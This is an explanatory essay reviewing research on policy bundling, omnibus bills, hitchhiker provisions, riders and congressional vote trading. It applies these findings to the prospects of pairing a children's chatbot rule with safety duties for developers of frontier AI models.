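An added measure can also drive away people who would have supported the original proposal. Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, found no addition that attracted more support than it lost.

They divided 2,521 American adults at random into five groups. One group rated four climate policies with nothing added, including a carbon tax and a requirement for carbon-free electricity. The other groups rated the same policies combined with a pause on new environmental regulations, better infrastructure, economic redistribution or a social justice measure. Ratings ran from 0 ("strongly oppose") to 1 ("strongly support").

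Adding a pause on regulations, which tends to appeal to conservatives, reduced average support by 0.08, about a quarter of the distance between "slightly oppose" and "slightly support". Liberals became less supportive, and conservatives did not become more so. Adding social justice measures, which tend to appeal to liberals, reduced average support by 0.05. Conservatives became less supportive, and liberal support did not rise enough to offset the drop.

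The pause on regulations also halved the gap between liberals and conservatives, from 0.27 to 0.13. The gap narrowed because liberals liked the package less, so it isn't a sign of progress towards a compromise. Marshall and colleagues suggest that people may weigh the parts they dislike more heavily than the parts they like, but the experiment did not test this directly.

Infrastructure is probably the closest match to a rule that protects children from chatbots, because national polls show that it is popular across party lines. At least in this experiment, adding it to a contested measure made no significant difference to support, and neither did adding economic redistribution.

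Bergquist and colleagues had found clear gains from some similar economic measures. Differences in the survey questions may explain part of the contrast with Marshall and colleagues' results. Bergquist and colleagues asked people to compare packages, and an extra benefit can make one package look better than another even to someone who would oppose both. Marshall and colleagues asked people how much they supported a single proposal. They also averaged the results for four kinds of redistribution, including higher taxes on households earning over $400,000, and made sure half their sample was conservative. The surveys were also two years apart. Neither experiment can show which of these differences mattered most.

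*The effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy* (Fesenfeld, 2022) compared single measures with packages more directly. In the study, 9,115 respondents in the United States and Germany judged policies to reduce meat consumption and the use of fossil-fuel cars. Some saw one measure at a time, and others saw combinations of the same measures. People thought packages would do more to reduce pollution but would also restrict their lives more. More complicated packages sometimes led them to focus on the most obvious costs, though this did not fundamentally reverse their preferences. Fesenfeld concluded that policymakers can increase support by combining popular and unpopular measures.

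In *Policy packaging can make food system transformation feasible*, Fesenfeld, Wicki and colleagues (2020) ran conjoint experiments on food policy in China, Germany and the United States. Citizens were often willing to support costly policies, but their support depended on the country, the combination of measures, how strict the measures were and how the government would use the revenue.

### Testing a package of AI rules

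These surveys were all about climate or food policy. People may react differently to AI rules, especially if they have strong feelings about children's safety and have never heard of a safety plan for an AI model. A similar experiment could test this by asking each person whether they support one randomly chosen proposal: a chatbot rule, a safety plan requirement, or a bill that contains both.

Suppose 80 percent supported the chatbot rule, 55 percent the safety plan and 65 percent the combined bill. The safety plan would gain 10 points from the pairing, and the chatbot rule would lose 15. A legislator whose chatbot rule would pass anyway might not want to risk losing that support. To detect a difference of five points with reasonable confidence, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group. They could then use a conjoint experiment to see whether incident reports or outside audits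 would gain more than safety plans do from being paired with the chatbot rule.

Another experiment could test whether passing the safety plan in a package helps it survive. Researchers would tell all participants that the chatbot rule and the safety plan are both law, but tell half that the two passed in one bill and half that they passed in separate bills. Participants would then say whether they supported repealing the safety plan alone. If the two halves gave the same answers, passing the plan in a package would not have made the public more willing to defend it.

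### From students and survey respondents to legislators

Unlike legislators, Casella and Palfrey's students knew exactly what every result was worth to everyone and could complete a trade within seconds. They still missed profitable trades in committees of only five, so legislators who know less about each other may need someone to organise a logroll. But legislators have staff to help them and years to learn what their colleagues want. They also have to explain unpopular votes to their constituents, which the students did not have to do.

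No student could decide which proposals came to a vote or combine them in a single bill. The laboratory results are therefore a better guide to bargains between equals than to a committee chair's take-it-or-leave-it package.

Surveys are most useful for judging whether voters might reward or punish a legislator for supporting a package. But people in an experiment read a short, balanced description of every part, while during a real campaign they may hear only about the part an opponent attacks. Bergquist and colleagues note that opinions can also change as politicians debate a policy and people experience its effects. A survey of the public can't measure how hard AI developers will lobby a committee chair to remove the safety plan.

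## Bill histories in Congress: do attached measures become law?

Bill histories follow real measures until they become law or fail, so unlike surveys and laboratory games, they include the work of lobbyists, committee chairs and party leaders. Political scientists have compiled thousands of these histories for Congress. They show that a measure included in a large package almost always becomes law, but they are much weaker evidence of how many of those measures would have failed without the package.

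### What counts as an omnibus bill

To find omnibus bills, Krutz started with 1,180 major bills from 1949 to 1994. He chose them mainly by how much space they got in the *Congressional Quarterly Almanac*, a yearly record of Congress's work. He could not rely on titles, because members can call any bill "omnibus" to make it sound important, and some of the largest packages don't have the word in their names.

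He then used a scheme that sorts policy into 19 broad areas, such as health and defence, and 224 narrower ones. A major bill counted as omnibus if it covered at least three broad areas or ten narrow ones. It also had to be unusually long, with a word count more than one standard deviation above the average for major bills. (A standard deviation measures how widely a set of numbers is spread.)

This left 242 omnibus bills, and over 98 percent of them became law. They also took up more of Congress's attention over time. Their share of the Almanac's coverage of major bills rose from about 15 percent between 1949 and 1980 to 39 percent between 1981 and 1994.

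To find out what the packages contained, Krutz read the Almanac's accounts of 3,190 bills that Congress seriously considered between 1979 and 1994. Leaders had attached 511 of them, or 16 percent, to omnibus bills. A 1992 tax bill for urban aid, for example, covered five broad policy areas and included six other bills.

### 98 percent against 28 percent

The attached bills did far better than the rest. The last row of the table is calculated from Krutz's percentages.

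| | Attached to an omnibus bill | Not attached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of bills | 511 | 2,679 |
| Share that became law | 98% | 28% |
| Approximate number that became law | 501 | 750 |

About 40 percent of the bills that became law did so inside a package. Leaders choose which bills to attach, and Krutz calls them "close to perfectly strategic" in building packages that will pass. The attached bills, 98 percent of which became law, may therefore have differed from the start from the others, 28 percent of which did. Because of this *selection problem*, the gap does not mean that attaching a bill raises its chances by 70 percentage points.

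Krutz's figures don't show how many laws packaging added, because nobody knows what would have happened to the same bills without the package. Suppose leaders attach 100 bills and 98 become law. The package added 18 laws if 80 of the bills would have passed alone, but 88 if only 10 would have.

The error could go in either direction. Leaders reject additions that would lose them votes, so the attached bills may have had fewer determined opponents than a typical bill. But Krutz also found that leaders were more likely to attach bills that faced opposition, and those bills might have done worse than 28 percent on their own.

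The 98 percent also leaves out failed attempts. If a sponsor asks leaders to attach a measure and they refuse, the measure counts as unattached. A legislator deciding whether to try this route needs to know how often leaders agree. If they accept one request in five, her measure has about a 20 percent chance of becoming law that way.

Individual cases can be better evidence than the averages when a measure has already failed on its own. By 1982, a federal airport development programme had been defunct for two years. Its supporters had repeatedly failed to get a new version to the floor, partly because nine committees had a say in it. Two senior senators, Bob Dole and Bob Packwood, attached the new version to a popular tax bill. Norman Mineta, who chaired the House subcommittee on aviation, said the measure would otherwise have attracted contentious amendments.

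A few years later, President Reagan promised to veto several separate health bills, including measures on child vaccination and Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Congressional leaders combined them with health programmes he favoured, and he signed the package despite expressing major reservations. Packaging probably changed the outcome in both cases, but Krutz chose them to illustrate how packages work, so they may not be typical.

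None of this necessarily applies to the legislator's plan for her AI bill. A chatbot rule may be popular, but unlike a budget, it can fail without shutting down the government.

### Which bills leaders attach

Krutz used logistic regression, or *logit*, to study which bills leaders attach to packages. This method estimates how each feature of a bill is related to the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, here whether leaders attached the bill, when the other features stay the same.

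He reported each effect as a change from a probability of 0.5. In a logit model, a small change in a bill's features shifts the probability most at that point, so he called these maximum effects. But leaders attached only 16 percent of the bills he studied. The right-hand column of the table shows the effects his estimates imply for a bill that starts with a 16 percent chance of being attached.

| Feature of the bill or its circumstances | Change from a probability of 0.5 | Chance of attachment if it starts at 16% |
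| --- | --- | --- |
| The president opposes it | +0.39 | 61% |
| More committees share its subject (by one standard deviation) | +0.36 | 54% |
| It faces opposition in Congress | +0.30 | 43% |
| It provides local benefits, such as a dam or defence contract | +0.23 | 34% |
| A member of the majority party sponsored it | +0.19 | 29% |
| Different parties control Congress and the presidency | +0.17 | 27% |
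| It is more prominent (by one standard deviation) | −0.44 | 1% |

Greater prominence lowers the chance by 44 percentage points if it starts at 50 percent, but by only about 15 points if it starts at 16 percent. Presidential opposition raises the chance slightly more from the lower starting point than from the higher one, so "maximum" is only a rough description for effects this large.

Leaders use packages to advance contested bills that would struggle alone, but they avoid attaching very prominent ones. Krutz argues that this is because members want to debate important bills and presidents want the chance to veto them separately. If leaders often hid major policies inside packages, members might turn against them and the president might start vetoing the packages.

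Suppose a bill of average prominence has a 16 percent chance of being attached. Based on Krutz's estimates, its chance would rise to 43 percent if it faced opposition in Congress, but would fall to about 5 percent if it faced opposition and were also one standard deviation more prominent.

This could be a serious obstacle for frontier duties. A requirement to report dangerous incidents might be contested but obscure enough for leaders to slip into a larger bill. A well-publicised fight over the safety of the most powerful AI models would make that much harder. Campaigning loudly for a duty may win votes for a separate bill but make leaders less willing to attach the duty to a larger one.

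The estimate for prominence has a weakness, however. Krutz measured prominence by how many lines the Almanac gave a bill, but the Almanac covered some attached bills only in its article on the package. If attaching a bill reduced its separate coverage, attached bills would look less prominent than they were. Leaders may therefore be less wary of prominent bills than the estimate suggests.

The finding on committees is more encouraging for AI policy, which could easily involve committees on commerce, science, defence and the courts. A package lets leaders avoid disputes among committees that share a subject. Health was the subject most divided among committees, and it supplied 66 of the 511 attached bills, more than any other. Krutz also found that a divided subject and opposition in Congress together raised a bill's chances by more than their separate effects combined.

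His model leaves much unexplained. It was right 89 percent of the time, but simply guessing that leaders would attach none of the bills would have been right 84 percent of the time. Private promises, a senator's upcoming election and luck probably account for some of the model's errors.

### Bills inside other bills

Congress now passes fewer but longer laws. According to the Pew Research Center, the Congress of 1955–56 enacted more than 1,000 laws, averaging under two pages each. The Congress of 2017–18 enacted 442. With fewer separate laws passing, members have more reason to try to attach their measures to other members' bills.

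In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson (2019) studied "hitchhikers", their term for bills that become law as provisions of other bills. They identified hitchhikers with software that works like a plagiarism detector, comparing the text of bills that seemed to have died with the text of new laws. In a summary for LegBranch, *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, they report that about half of the bills that became law over two decades did so as hitchhikers.

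That is more than the 40 percent in Krutz's data, but the two studies counted differently. Krutz looked only at very large packages and at bills that Congress had seriously considered. Casas Salleras and colleagues counted every bill whose whole text turned up in another law of any size. Their figure still leaves out bills that Congress enacted only in part and bills from one Congress that became law in the next.

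A famous example is the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, which began as a seven-page bill about mortgage help for military personnel and grew to about 900 pages. No Republican voted for it, yet it included many provisions that Republicans had first proposed. One of them, on nursing home transparency, came from years of committee work by both parties.

Hitchhiking is especially useful to members with little power. About twice as many members can claim at least one legislative success if hitchhikers count, and the additional members are more often from the minority party or outside the leadership. Senators also hitchhike because the Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House, so a senator who wants to change a tax has to put the proposal into a House bill. More Senate bills become law inside House bills than on their own.

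Members introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical Congress, but Casas Salleras and colleagues worked backwards from enacted laws. Their findings therefore don't show that half of the members who try to insert a bill succeed.

Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, give a fuller picture by following two groups of bills forward. The first is bills by senators that either got through committee or skipped it and received active consideration on the floor, about 550 in each two-year Congress. The second is House-passed bills that reached the Senate, more than 700 in each Congress.

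| What happened to the bills | 2017–18 | 2019–20 | 2021–22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senators' bills that became law alone | 24% | 21% | 29% |
| Senators' bills that became law inside another bill | 7% | 10% | 18% |
| Senators' bills that died in the Senate | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| House-passed bills that became law alone | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| House-passed bills that became law inside another bill | 7% | 8% | 12% |

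In *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, a study covering 30 years, Volden, Wiseman and colleagues report that it has become much more common for bills to become law inside other bills. The number of senators' bills that did so rose from 36 to 102.

These figures partly address the selection problem. As the share of bills passing inside packages rose, the share passing alone stayed at 28 percent for House-passed bills and went up for senators' bills. The share passing alone should have fallen if leaders had simply moved bills that would have passed alone into packages. This suggests that packages rescued some bills that would otherwise have died. But the figures cover only three Congresses, the party in control changed during that period, and the later bills may have been easier to pass.

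### Getting into a spending package

Party leaders receive requests from all over Congress to add measures to the annual spending package. In *Just How Unorthodox?*, Reynolds and Hanson (2023) traced 235 non-spending measures that were added to the packages of 2007 to 2016 and matched them to 374 earlier bills. They also interviewed ten people who had helped decide what to add, including leadership staff, committee staff and Tom Cole, a senior Republican congressman.

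Members had already introduced at least one matching bill for 94 percent of the additions. Most of those bills had not advanced far in Congress, and they had usually received fewer hearings and committee votes than the important laws of the same years.

Some bills had stalled over matters that hardly anyone outside a district would notice. A committee aide described Louisiana homeowners who found they did not clearly own their homes because of a nineteenth-century surveying error. A handful of senators were blocking even small public land bills, so the responsible committees began bundling these bills and looking for a must-pass bill to attach them to.

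Leaders rarely accept an addition until the committee that handles the subject has approved its content, usually in private. They also want to know whether members are familiar with the idea, whether its sponsor has tried other routes, and whether it will lose the package any votes. A Senate leadership aide warned that a member who turns up the day before is too late. A former aide to the Senate's spending committee said successful additions were almost always "additive to the vote totals in both bodies".

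Despite these rules, a frontier duty that AI developers oppose could be added if a senior committee negotiator insists on it. Additions negotiated between committees need approval from the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the relevant committee in each chamber, an arrangement known as the "Four Corners". A House committee aide told Reynolds and Hanson that each of the four begins by naming something they must have, often a measure the others dislike. The negotiators then build the rest of the deal around these items, which they call tent poles.

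A frontier duty could become law this way if it were the top priority of one of the four. The others would then accept it in return for their own priorities, which would make it part of a real logroll. A duty that ranked only third or fourth on someone's list would have to be uncontroversial enough for all four to accept.

Both parties take part in these deals, but the bills added to packages tend to have slightly less bipartisan support than laws overall. Reynolds and Hanson scored bills from 0, when all of a bill's cosponsors belong to one party, to 1, when they are evenly divided between the parties. The average was 0.32 for the added bills and 0.38 for all laws.

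Reynolds and Hanson could not calculate how much a package improves a measure's chances, because nobody keeps a list of the measures that leaders considered and turned down. They chose not to substitute all introduced bills, since most of those were never serious candidates. The same gap in the data makes Krutz's 98 percent hard to interpret.

### Why Senate majorities build packages

Congress traditionally passed its annual spending bills one at a time. Passing them separately gives the Senate's minority party many chances to offer awkward amendments or to filibuster. Hanson (2010), in *Taming the Senate*, argues that leaders combine the bills to avoid both. The package contains something for most members, and blocking it could shut down the government.

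Hanson studied spending bills from the mid-1970s to 2009. He argues that majorities are most likely to use packages when their typical member is politically far from the senators whose votes they need. Both divided and united majorities can face this gap. Divided ones use packages mainly to get the budget passed, while united ones are more likely to add policies that the minority opposes.

His account of a spending package in January 2004 shows how much power this gives the majority. Senate Democrats, then in the minority, had won amendments on overtime pay and on the concentration of media ownership. Protecting overtime pay was popular with the public and divided Republicans. But when negotiators from the two chambers met to settle the final text, the Republican majority removed the amendments, and the rules did not allow senators to put them back.

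Democrats could still filibuster the package, and at first they did. The Republican leader, Bill Frist, called a second vote on ending debate, confident that the public would blame Democrats if the government ran out of money. Eleven members of the Democratic caucus switched to supporting the motion, which passed 61 to 32.

The 2004 overtime measure was popular, had passed the Senate, and was already part of a must-pass bill. The package still helped the measure's opponents, who controlled the final text and took it out. An amendment that puts a frontier duty into a package may therefore achieve little unless its supporters, or people who need their votes, also control the last round of negotiations.

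Hanson's earlier work and his later work with Reynolds describe different roles for party leaders. In the earlier account, leaders forced a partisan result on the minority in 2004, while most people interviewed in 2019 described leaders as coordinators who left the details to committees. The number of votes a majority can count on from its own members may explain part of the difference. According to the interviews, House Republicans in the years after 2010 could not pass spending bills without Democratic votes, so Democrats had to agree to the bills' contents.

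### Riders that limit agencies

Reynolds and Hanson left many of the most disputed additions to spending bills out of their study, including *limitation riders*, which forbid an agency to spend money on a particular activity. The political scientist Jason MacDonald argued in 2010 that these riders are an important way for Congress to control what agencies do, and that researchers who look only at ordinary laws overlook them.

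A limitation rider can block enforcement of a law without repealing it. Suppose Congress had required outside audits of the most powerful AI models and given a federal agency the job of enforcing them. Opponents who lacked the votes to repeal the requirement could still attach a rider that barred the agency from spending money on enforcement. The audits would remain legally required. Such a rider usually lasts only as long as the spending law that contains it, so opponents would have to get it passed again the next year.

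The same tactic can therefore help one side pass a duty on frontier AI developers and help the other side weaken it later. A duty that developers must meet largely on their own, such as publishing a safety plan, would be harder to weaken this way than one that depends on government auditors. But a rider could still stop officials from penalising developers who ignored the duty.

A president who dislikes a rider can threaten to veto the whole spending bill. In a 2016 study, Hans Hassell and Samuel Kernell found that such threats help get riders removed or softened before the final vote. This seems to conflict with Krutz's finding that leaders are more likely to attach measures the president opposes. Both findings could be true if leaders attach many such measures and then drop some while bargaining with the president over the final text.

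But carrying out the threat could close parts of the government. Congressional leaders can guess that a president won't go that far over a minor rider, which is one more reason obscure measures do well in packages.

### Can an unpopular addition sink a popular bill?

A *killer amendment* is a change that causes a bill to fail when it would otherwise have passed. Opponents of the bill may vote for the amendment even though they dislike it, because they expect it to drive away some of the bill's supporters.

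In the earlier example with three blocs, suppose Bloc C now opposes the chatbot rule, and the safety plan requirement is strict enough to leave Bloc B worse off by 3.

| Law enacted | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C | Vote against no law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot rule alone | +2 | +2 | −1 | passes, 2–1 |
| Chatbot rule and safety plan | +5 | −1 | −4 | fails, 1–2 |

C can't defeat the chatbot rule alone. But if A proposes adding the safety plan, C can vote with A to pass the amendment, then with B to reject the whole bill. C gets the outcome it wanted most, no law at all, and A loses the chatbot rule because it tried to get both.

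The trick works only if A doesn't anticipate it or can't risk voting against its own proposal. If A withdraws the safety plan, the chatbot rule passes. Withdrawing it may be hard for a legislator who has promised voters both measures, since she would have to explain why she abandoned one.

Successful killer amendments appear to be very rare in Congress. John Wilkerson, who co-wrote the hitchhiker study, searched for them in the 1990s and found hardly any that had worked. Later searches by Jeffery Jenkins and Michael Munger and by Charles Finocchiaro and Jenkins also found very few convincing cases.

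One reason may be that many packages have votes to spare. A large trade bill in 1988 drew on the work of 14 House committees, and Krutz reports that it passed the House by 376 votes to 45. If an unpopular addition had turned 100 of its supporters against it, the bill would still have passed by 276 to 145. An AI bill expected to pass by two or three votes would fail if an addition turned just two supporters against it.

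Leaders also remove dangerous additions before anyone votes on them, and Reynolds and Hanson's interviews suggest that this is a routine part of assembling a package. Because the additions most likely to cause trouble may never reach the final vote, we can't conclude from the rarity of killer amendments that unpopular additions are harmless, or from the success of attached bills that attaching a bill is safe.

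Many unrelated measures fail to get into even the annual defence bill. The Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* describes a $900.6 billion version that left out measures on fertility treatment and housing. Supporters of a federal ban on state AI laws also failed to get it into a must-pass bill in 2025. In Congress, a contested frontier duty is more likely to be dropped from a package than to cause the package to fail. The risk to the whole bill is greater in a state legislature if the bill reaches the floor in the last days of a session with a narrow majority and nobody has time to take the duty out.

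## Roll-call studies: can vote trading be seen in the votes?

Legislators rarely announce that they have traded votes, and a roll call records the same "yes" from a member repaying a colleague's favour as from one who likes the bill. To find trades, researchers have to estimate how each member would have voted without a trade.

### What a trade would look like

Suppose a researcher is studying Senate votes on a sugar tariff and a lumber tariff. Tariffs are taxes on imports, and they help domestic producers by making foreign goods more expensive. She predicts each senator's votes from the senator's party, past votes on similar questions and the industries in the senator's state. Then she compares her predictions with the actual votes. The figures below are invented.

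| Senators from | Predicted support for the sugar tariff | Actual support | Predicted support for the lumber tariff | Actual support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sugar states | 90% | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Lumber states | 40% | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| Other states | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Sugar-state senators gave the lumber tariff 25 points more support than predicted, and lumber-state senators did the same for the sugar tariff. Vote trading would produce this pattern, but so would any unmeasured trait the two groups share. For example, voters in both groups of states may like high tariffs in general. If so, their senators should also support a tariff on glass more than predicted, even though neither group of states produces it.

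The economist Thomas Stratmann turned this idea into a statistical test. *The Effects of Logrolling on Congressional Voting* (Stratmann 1992) applied it to farm votes in Congress and found signs of trading coalitions on some votes but not others. As Dye and Sicotte (2010) explain in *The Institutional Determinants of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff*, the researcher first predicts every vote as if nobody traded. She then checks whether a member's predicted vote on lumber helps explain the same member's vote on sugar, after allowing for the state's own interest in sugar. She uses the predicted lumber vote because an unmeasured cause, such as ideology, could influence the actual votes on both.

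Stratmann's later paper, *Logrolling in the U.S. Congress* (1995), examined a wider range of votes on subsidies for cities, organised labour and farmers. It concluded that trading was widespread and that many Democrats had changed their votes because of it. The coalitions were also quite stable, although formal models suggest that a rival majority can usually break up a logroll. Stratmann found that the Democratic party helped its members make these deals. The main difficulty is telling a deal within a party from ordinary agreement, since an urban Democrat might support a labour subsidy without wanting anything in return.

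The test can also miss real trades because it is designed to detect exchanges between whole groups, such as senators from sugar states and senators from lumber states. If the sugar senators needed only three more votes and got them by trading with three individual senators, the averages might hardly change.

### The tariff of 1930

The Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930 gave researchers an unusually good chance to look for vote trades, because the Senate voted twice on many of the same tariffs. It debated the bill first as a "committee of the whole", a procedure that let any senator propose changes, and then again in ordinary session.

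Irwin (2017), in *The Hawley-Smoot Tariff and the Great Depression, 1928–1932*, describes how the Senate reversed earlier votes on sugar, cement and lumber. During the first debate, it cut the proposed sugar tariff from $2.20 per hundredweight to $1.75. Less than two months later, on the second day of the new stage, it raised the tariff to $2.50. Senator David Walsh of Massachusetts said colleagues had privately admitted that "votes have been and will be exchanged on all important items".

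The industries in each state had barely changed between the two votes, so they can't explain why senators switched. In *Log-Rolling and Economic Interests in the Passage of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff*, Irwin and Kroszner (1996) used a logit model to study votes on sugar, lumber, cement, glass and petroleum. Producers' interests in a senator's state helped explain the votes on four of the five goods. Using Stratmann's test, they also found coalitions among senators whose states had otherwise unrelated interests.

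The study covers these five goods because senators at the time had accused the goods' supporters of making a deal. That choice was sensible, but it means the results don't show how common vote trading was across the bill's roughly 3,300 items.

The reversals may have other causes. The worsening economy may have made senators more willing to protect local jobs. Republican leaders, who had lost control of the bill to an alliance of Democrats and farm-state Republicans, may also have put more pressure on their own members. Dye and Sicotte point out that party leaders could have applied this pressure while also arranging trades, since their control of the agenda made their promises more believable.

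Other researchers saw the law as a party measure. Only five Democratic senators voted for the final bill, and two statistical studies in 1994 found that party explained votes much better than local economic interests did. Dye and Sicotte argue that these findings are compatible with Irwin and Kroszner's because the researchers looked at different votes. Local interests helped shape individual tariffs, while party loyalty explained most of the support for the finished package.

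The few exceptions still mattered, because the Senate passed the final bill by only 44 votes to 42. Irwin says the five Democrats who backed it did so because of particular goods, including sugar in Louisiana, wool in Wyoming and fruit in Florida. If all five had voted no, the bill would have failed 39 to 47.

A final vote on an AI package could hide a trade in the same way, splitting along party lines even though a private deal had put the safety plan requirement into the bill. Votes on amendments, if the chamber held any, would be more revealing. A vote on a popular chatbot rule might reveal very little, because a researcher can't tell who traded for it if almost everyone votes yes.

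### Senators who went to the same university

In *Friends in High Places*, Cohen and Malloy looked for trades between people who already had a reason to trust each other. They matched where 209 senators had studied to roughly 650,000 individual votes from 1989 to 2008, then asked whether senators followed the votes of colleagues who had attended the same university.

In one of their examples, Zell Miller, a Democrat from Georgia, joined Phil Gramm, a Republican from Texas, in voting for a 2001 spending bill that benefited the energy industry. Energy mattered much less in Georgia than in Texas, and Georgia's other Democratic senator voted no. But Miller and Gramm had both studied at the University of Georgia. By itself this is weak evidence, since Miller often sided with Republicans and spoke at their 2004 convention.

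The statistical comparison allowed for the votes of the senator's party and the state's other senator, and for how often the senator usually voted yes. When the share of a senator's fellow alumni voting yes was one standard deviation higher, the senator was about 2 percentage points more likely to vote yes. Each additional colleague had more influence if they had taken the same degree at the same time as the senator.

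Shared backgrounds might explain this without any trading, since people who attended the same university may have similar opinions. Cohen and Malloy therefore looked for situations in which a trade would be especially useful. They used each bill's text to identify the industries it affected, then checked whether any public company in those industries had its headquarters in a senator's state. If none did, they assumed the senator had little at stake and could easily trade the vote away. They also identified roll calls where the count was close to the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, when each extra vote was most valuable.

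University ties mattered more when a vote was close and when the senator had little at stake, and they mattered most when both were true. Cohen and Malloy then divided each senator's fellow alumni into those with a stake in the bill and those without one. Only the votes of alumni with a stake had a clear effect. This counts against shared opinions as the explanation, because shared opinions should have made senators vote most like the alumni who had no local interest affecting their votes. In the situation most favourable to a trade, a one standard deviation rise in support among alumni with a stake made a senator about 5 percentage points more likely to vote yes. That effect was 57 percent as large as the corresponding effect of support from the state's other senator.

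This is good evidence that friends influence how senators vote, but it doesn't show that the friends returned the favor. A senator who knows little about an energy bill might simply trust a friend from an energy state. Cohen and Malloy report some possible rewards. States received about 5 percent more money for local projects when their senators' ties to the three most powerful committees were one standard deviation stronger. Senators who refused to go along with their fellow alumni also had less success influencing them later.

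Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and Patacchini (2023) did a similar study of the House from 2005 to 2015 in *Logrolling in Congress*. They compared the same member's votes on different questions about the same bill, which helps rule out that friends voted together only because they both liked the bill. They judged what each member cared about from the bills that member had sponsored or cosponsored.

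Friends had the most influence when a bill mattered neither to the member nor to the member's party, state delegation or committee colleagues. In some comparisons, members were 55 times more likely to follow their friends on these bills than on bills that mattered to them and to one of those groups. A ratio that large means friends had almost no influence on votes the members really cared about.

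Battaglini and colleagues also tested whether trading helped the members who did it. Members who traded more were no better at getting their own bills through Congress, but they were more likely to win promotion, for example to a powerful committee or a leadership post. This was true both of members who gave support and of those who received it. They may therefore have been showing loyalty to advance their careers, rather than exchanging support for each other's bills.

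Matching votes may also come from shared lobbyists. LegBranch's *Connections are the currency of Washington lobbyists* reports that in the Congress of 2005–06, two members were more likely to vote alike if the same lobbyist had donated to both, even after allowing for party, geography and committee assignments. Two legislators who unexpectedly vote together on AI may have made a deal or heard from the same lobbyists.

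Cohen and Malloy's results are fairly encouraging for a duty on developers of the most powerful AI models. Most legislators have no such developer in their district, so they may be willing to vote for the duty as a favour to a colleague who cares about it. But a developer's lobbyists can give them a reason to care, which makes the favour harder to get.

### Deals between European institutions

In the European Union, much of the bargaining takes place between the Council, which represents national governments, and the elected European Parliament. Their deals can cover several bills at once, with one institution giving way on one bill in return for a concession on another.

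In *Package Deals in EU Legislative Politics*, Kardasheva (2013) studied 1,465 legislative proposals that the EU finished considering between May 1999 and April 2007. She split them into 2,369 disputed issues across 19 policy areas so she could compare what the institutions wanted with what they got. She argues that package deals gave governments control over spending and let them adopt laws on time. In return, Parliament gained influence over some of the EU's most expensive policies.

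In her earlier thesis, *Legislative package deals in EU decision-making* (2009), Kardasheva found that how often these deals happened depended on whether a proposal distributed money or other benefits and on how urgent it was. Under the consultation procedure, Parliament gave an opinion but the Council made the decision. Parliament could still gain from urgency by delaying its opinion until governments offered something in return. Under co-decision, where both institutions had to approve the law, Parliament gained more when the Council was impatient.

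Urgency may not have caused all of these gains, since governments might have been more flexible on urgent proposals for other reasons. But the results suggest that supporters of a frontier duty should pair it with a law that has a deadline. A law that governments need this month gives supporters more to bargain with than a chatbot rule that can wait until next year.

### Farm subsidies and food stamps

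The longest-running logroll in American politics joins farm subsidies to food stamps, which help people on low incomes buy food. *Logrolling in an Institutional Context* (Ferejohn, 1986) describes how the alliance is supposed to have begun. Members from farming districts were finding it harder to pass subsidies, and urban members were struggling to get welfare programmes through a Congress with conservative leaders, so each group needed votes that the other could supply.

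Ferejohn found plenty of anecdotal evidence for this story, and members of all kinds agreed that there had been deals. In 1964 the House passed the food stamp programme and a bill to support cotton and wheat growers on the same day. In 1973 Congress put food stamps into the farm bill itself.

But Ferejohn argues that a logroll alone doesn't explain why the programmes passed. As in the earlier example of a voting cycle, a majority would have preferred some other package, and both farm and urban members could have looked for different partners. To explain why this deal succeeded, we also need to know which procedures kept the alternatives from winning.

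The farm bill's expiry dates help explain why supporters of farm programs and food stamps kept working together. Congress usually renews the bill about every five years. Without a renewal or extension, crop support eventually returns to rules from 1938 and 1949, which could force the government to support some products at very high prices. Few people want that, so members who support farm programs have a strong reason to build a majority. Food stamps can continue through annual spending laws, but their supporters still need votes to protect them from cuts.

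In 2013 House Republicans tried to separate the two programmes. The table shows the main House votes and each bill's cuts to food stamps over ten years.

| Date | Bill | Approximate food stamp cut | House vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2013 | Farm programmes and food stamps | $20 billion | failed, 195–234 |
| July 2013 | Farm programmes alone | none | passed, 216–208 |
| September 2013 | Food stamps alone | $39 billion | passed, 217–210 |
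| January 2014 | Farm programmes and food stamps | $8 billion | passed, 251–166 |

The joint bill failed in June. Most Democrats thought its cuts to food stamps were too deep, and 62 Republicans also voted no, many because they wanted it to spend less. Once the House had separated the programmes, Republicans could pass each half without any Democratic votes.

Neither half became law on its own. Democrats controlled the Senate, which had already passed a joint bill, and President Obama threatened to veto the farm-only version. House leaders recombined the programmes for negotiations with the Senate. In January 2014, 162 House Republicans and 89 House Democrats voted for the combined bill, and Obama signed it the next month. Members from farm districts no longer needed urban votes to pass a farm bill in the House, but they still needed the Democratic Senate and president to make it law.

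By 2025 Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency. They used that year's budget reconciliation law, which Senate Democrats could not filibuster, to change farm subsidies and food stamps without Democratic votes. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would increase spending on agriculture by more than $60 billion and cut food stamps by nearly $190 billion over ten years. The law tightened work requirements for food stamps and will make many states pay part of the cost of benefits. It also extended the main crop subsidies to 2031.

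Food stamps survived and kept most of their funding, but they took a large cut while farm programs gained a large increase. The farm side also no longer had to bargain again in the next year or two to keep its main subsidies. The alliance had lasted for decades because each side expected to need the other again. Sharing a bill with farm programs did not protect food stamps once a majority could write a different bill without food stamp supporters.

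### Could child safety and frontier safety form a lasting alliance?

The farm bill suggests that a trade lasts only if two organised groups keep needing each other's votes. Supporters of frontier duties may well need help from child-safety groups, which can draw on parents' concerns about a familiar danger. It is less clear what those supporters can offer in return if the chatbot rule can pass on its own.

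If the chatbot rule is a few votes short, legislators who care about frontier safety could supply them in return for support for their own measure. But this logroll might last only one session. Most regulations don't expire every five years, so the chatbot rule's supporters wouldn't need to come back for more votes.

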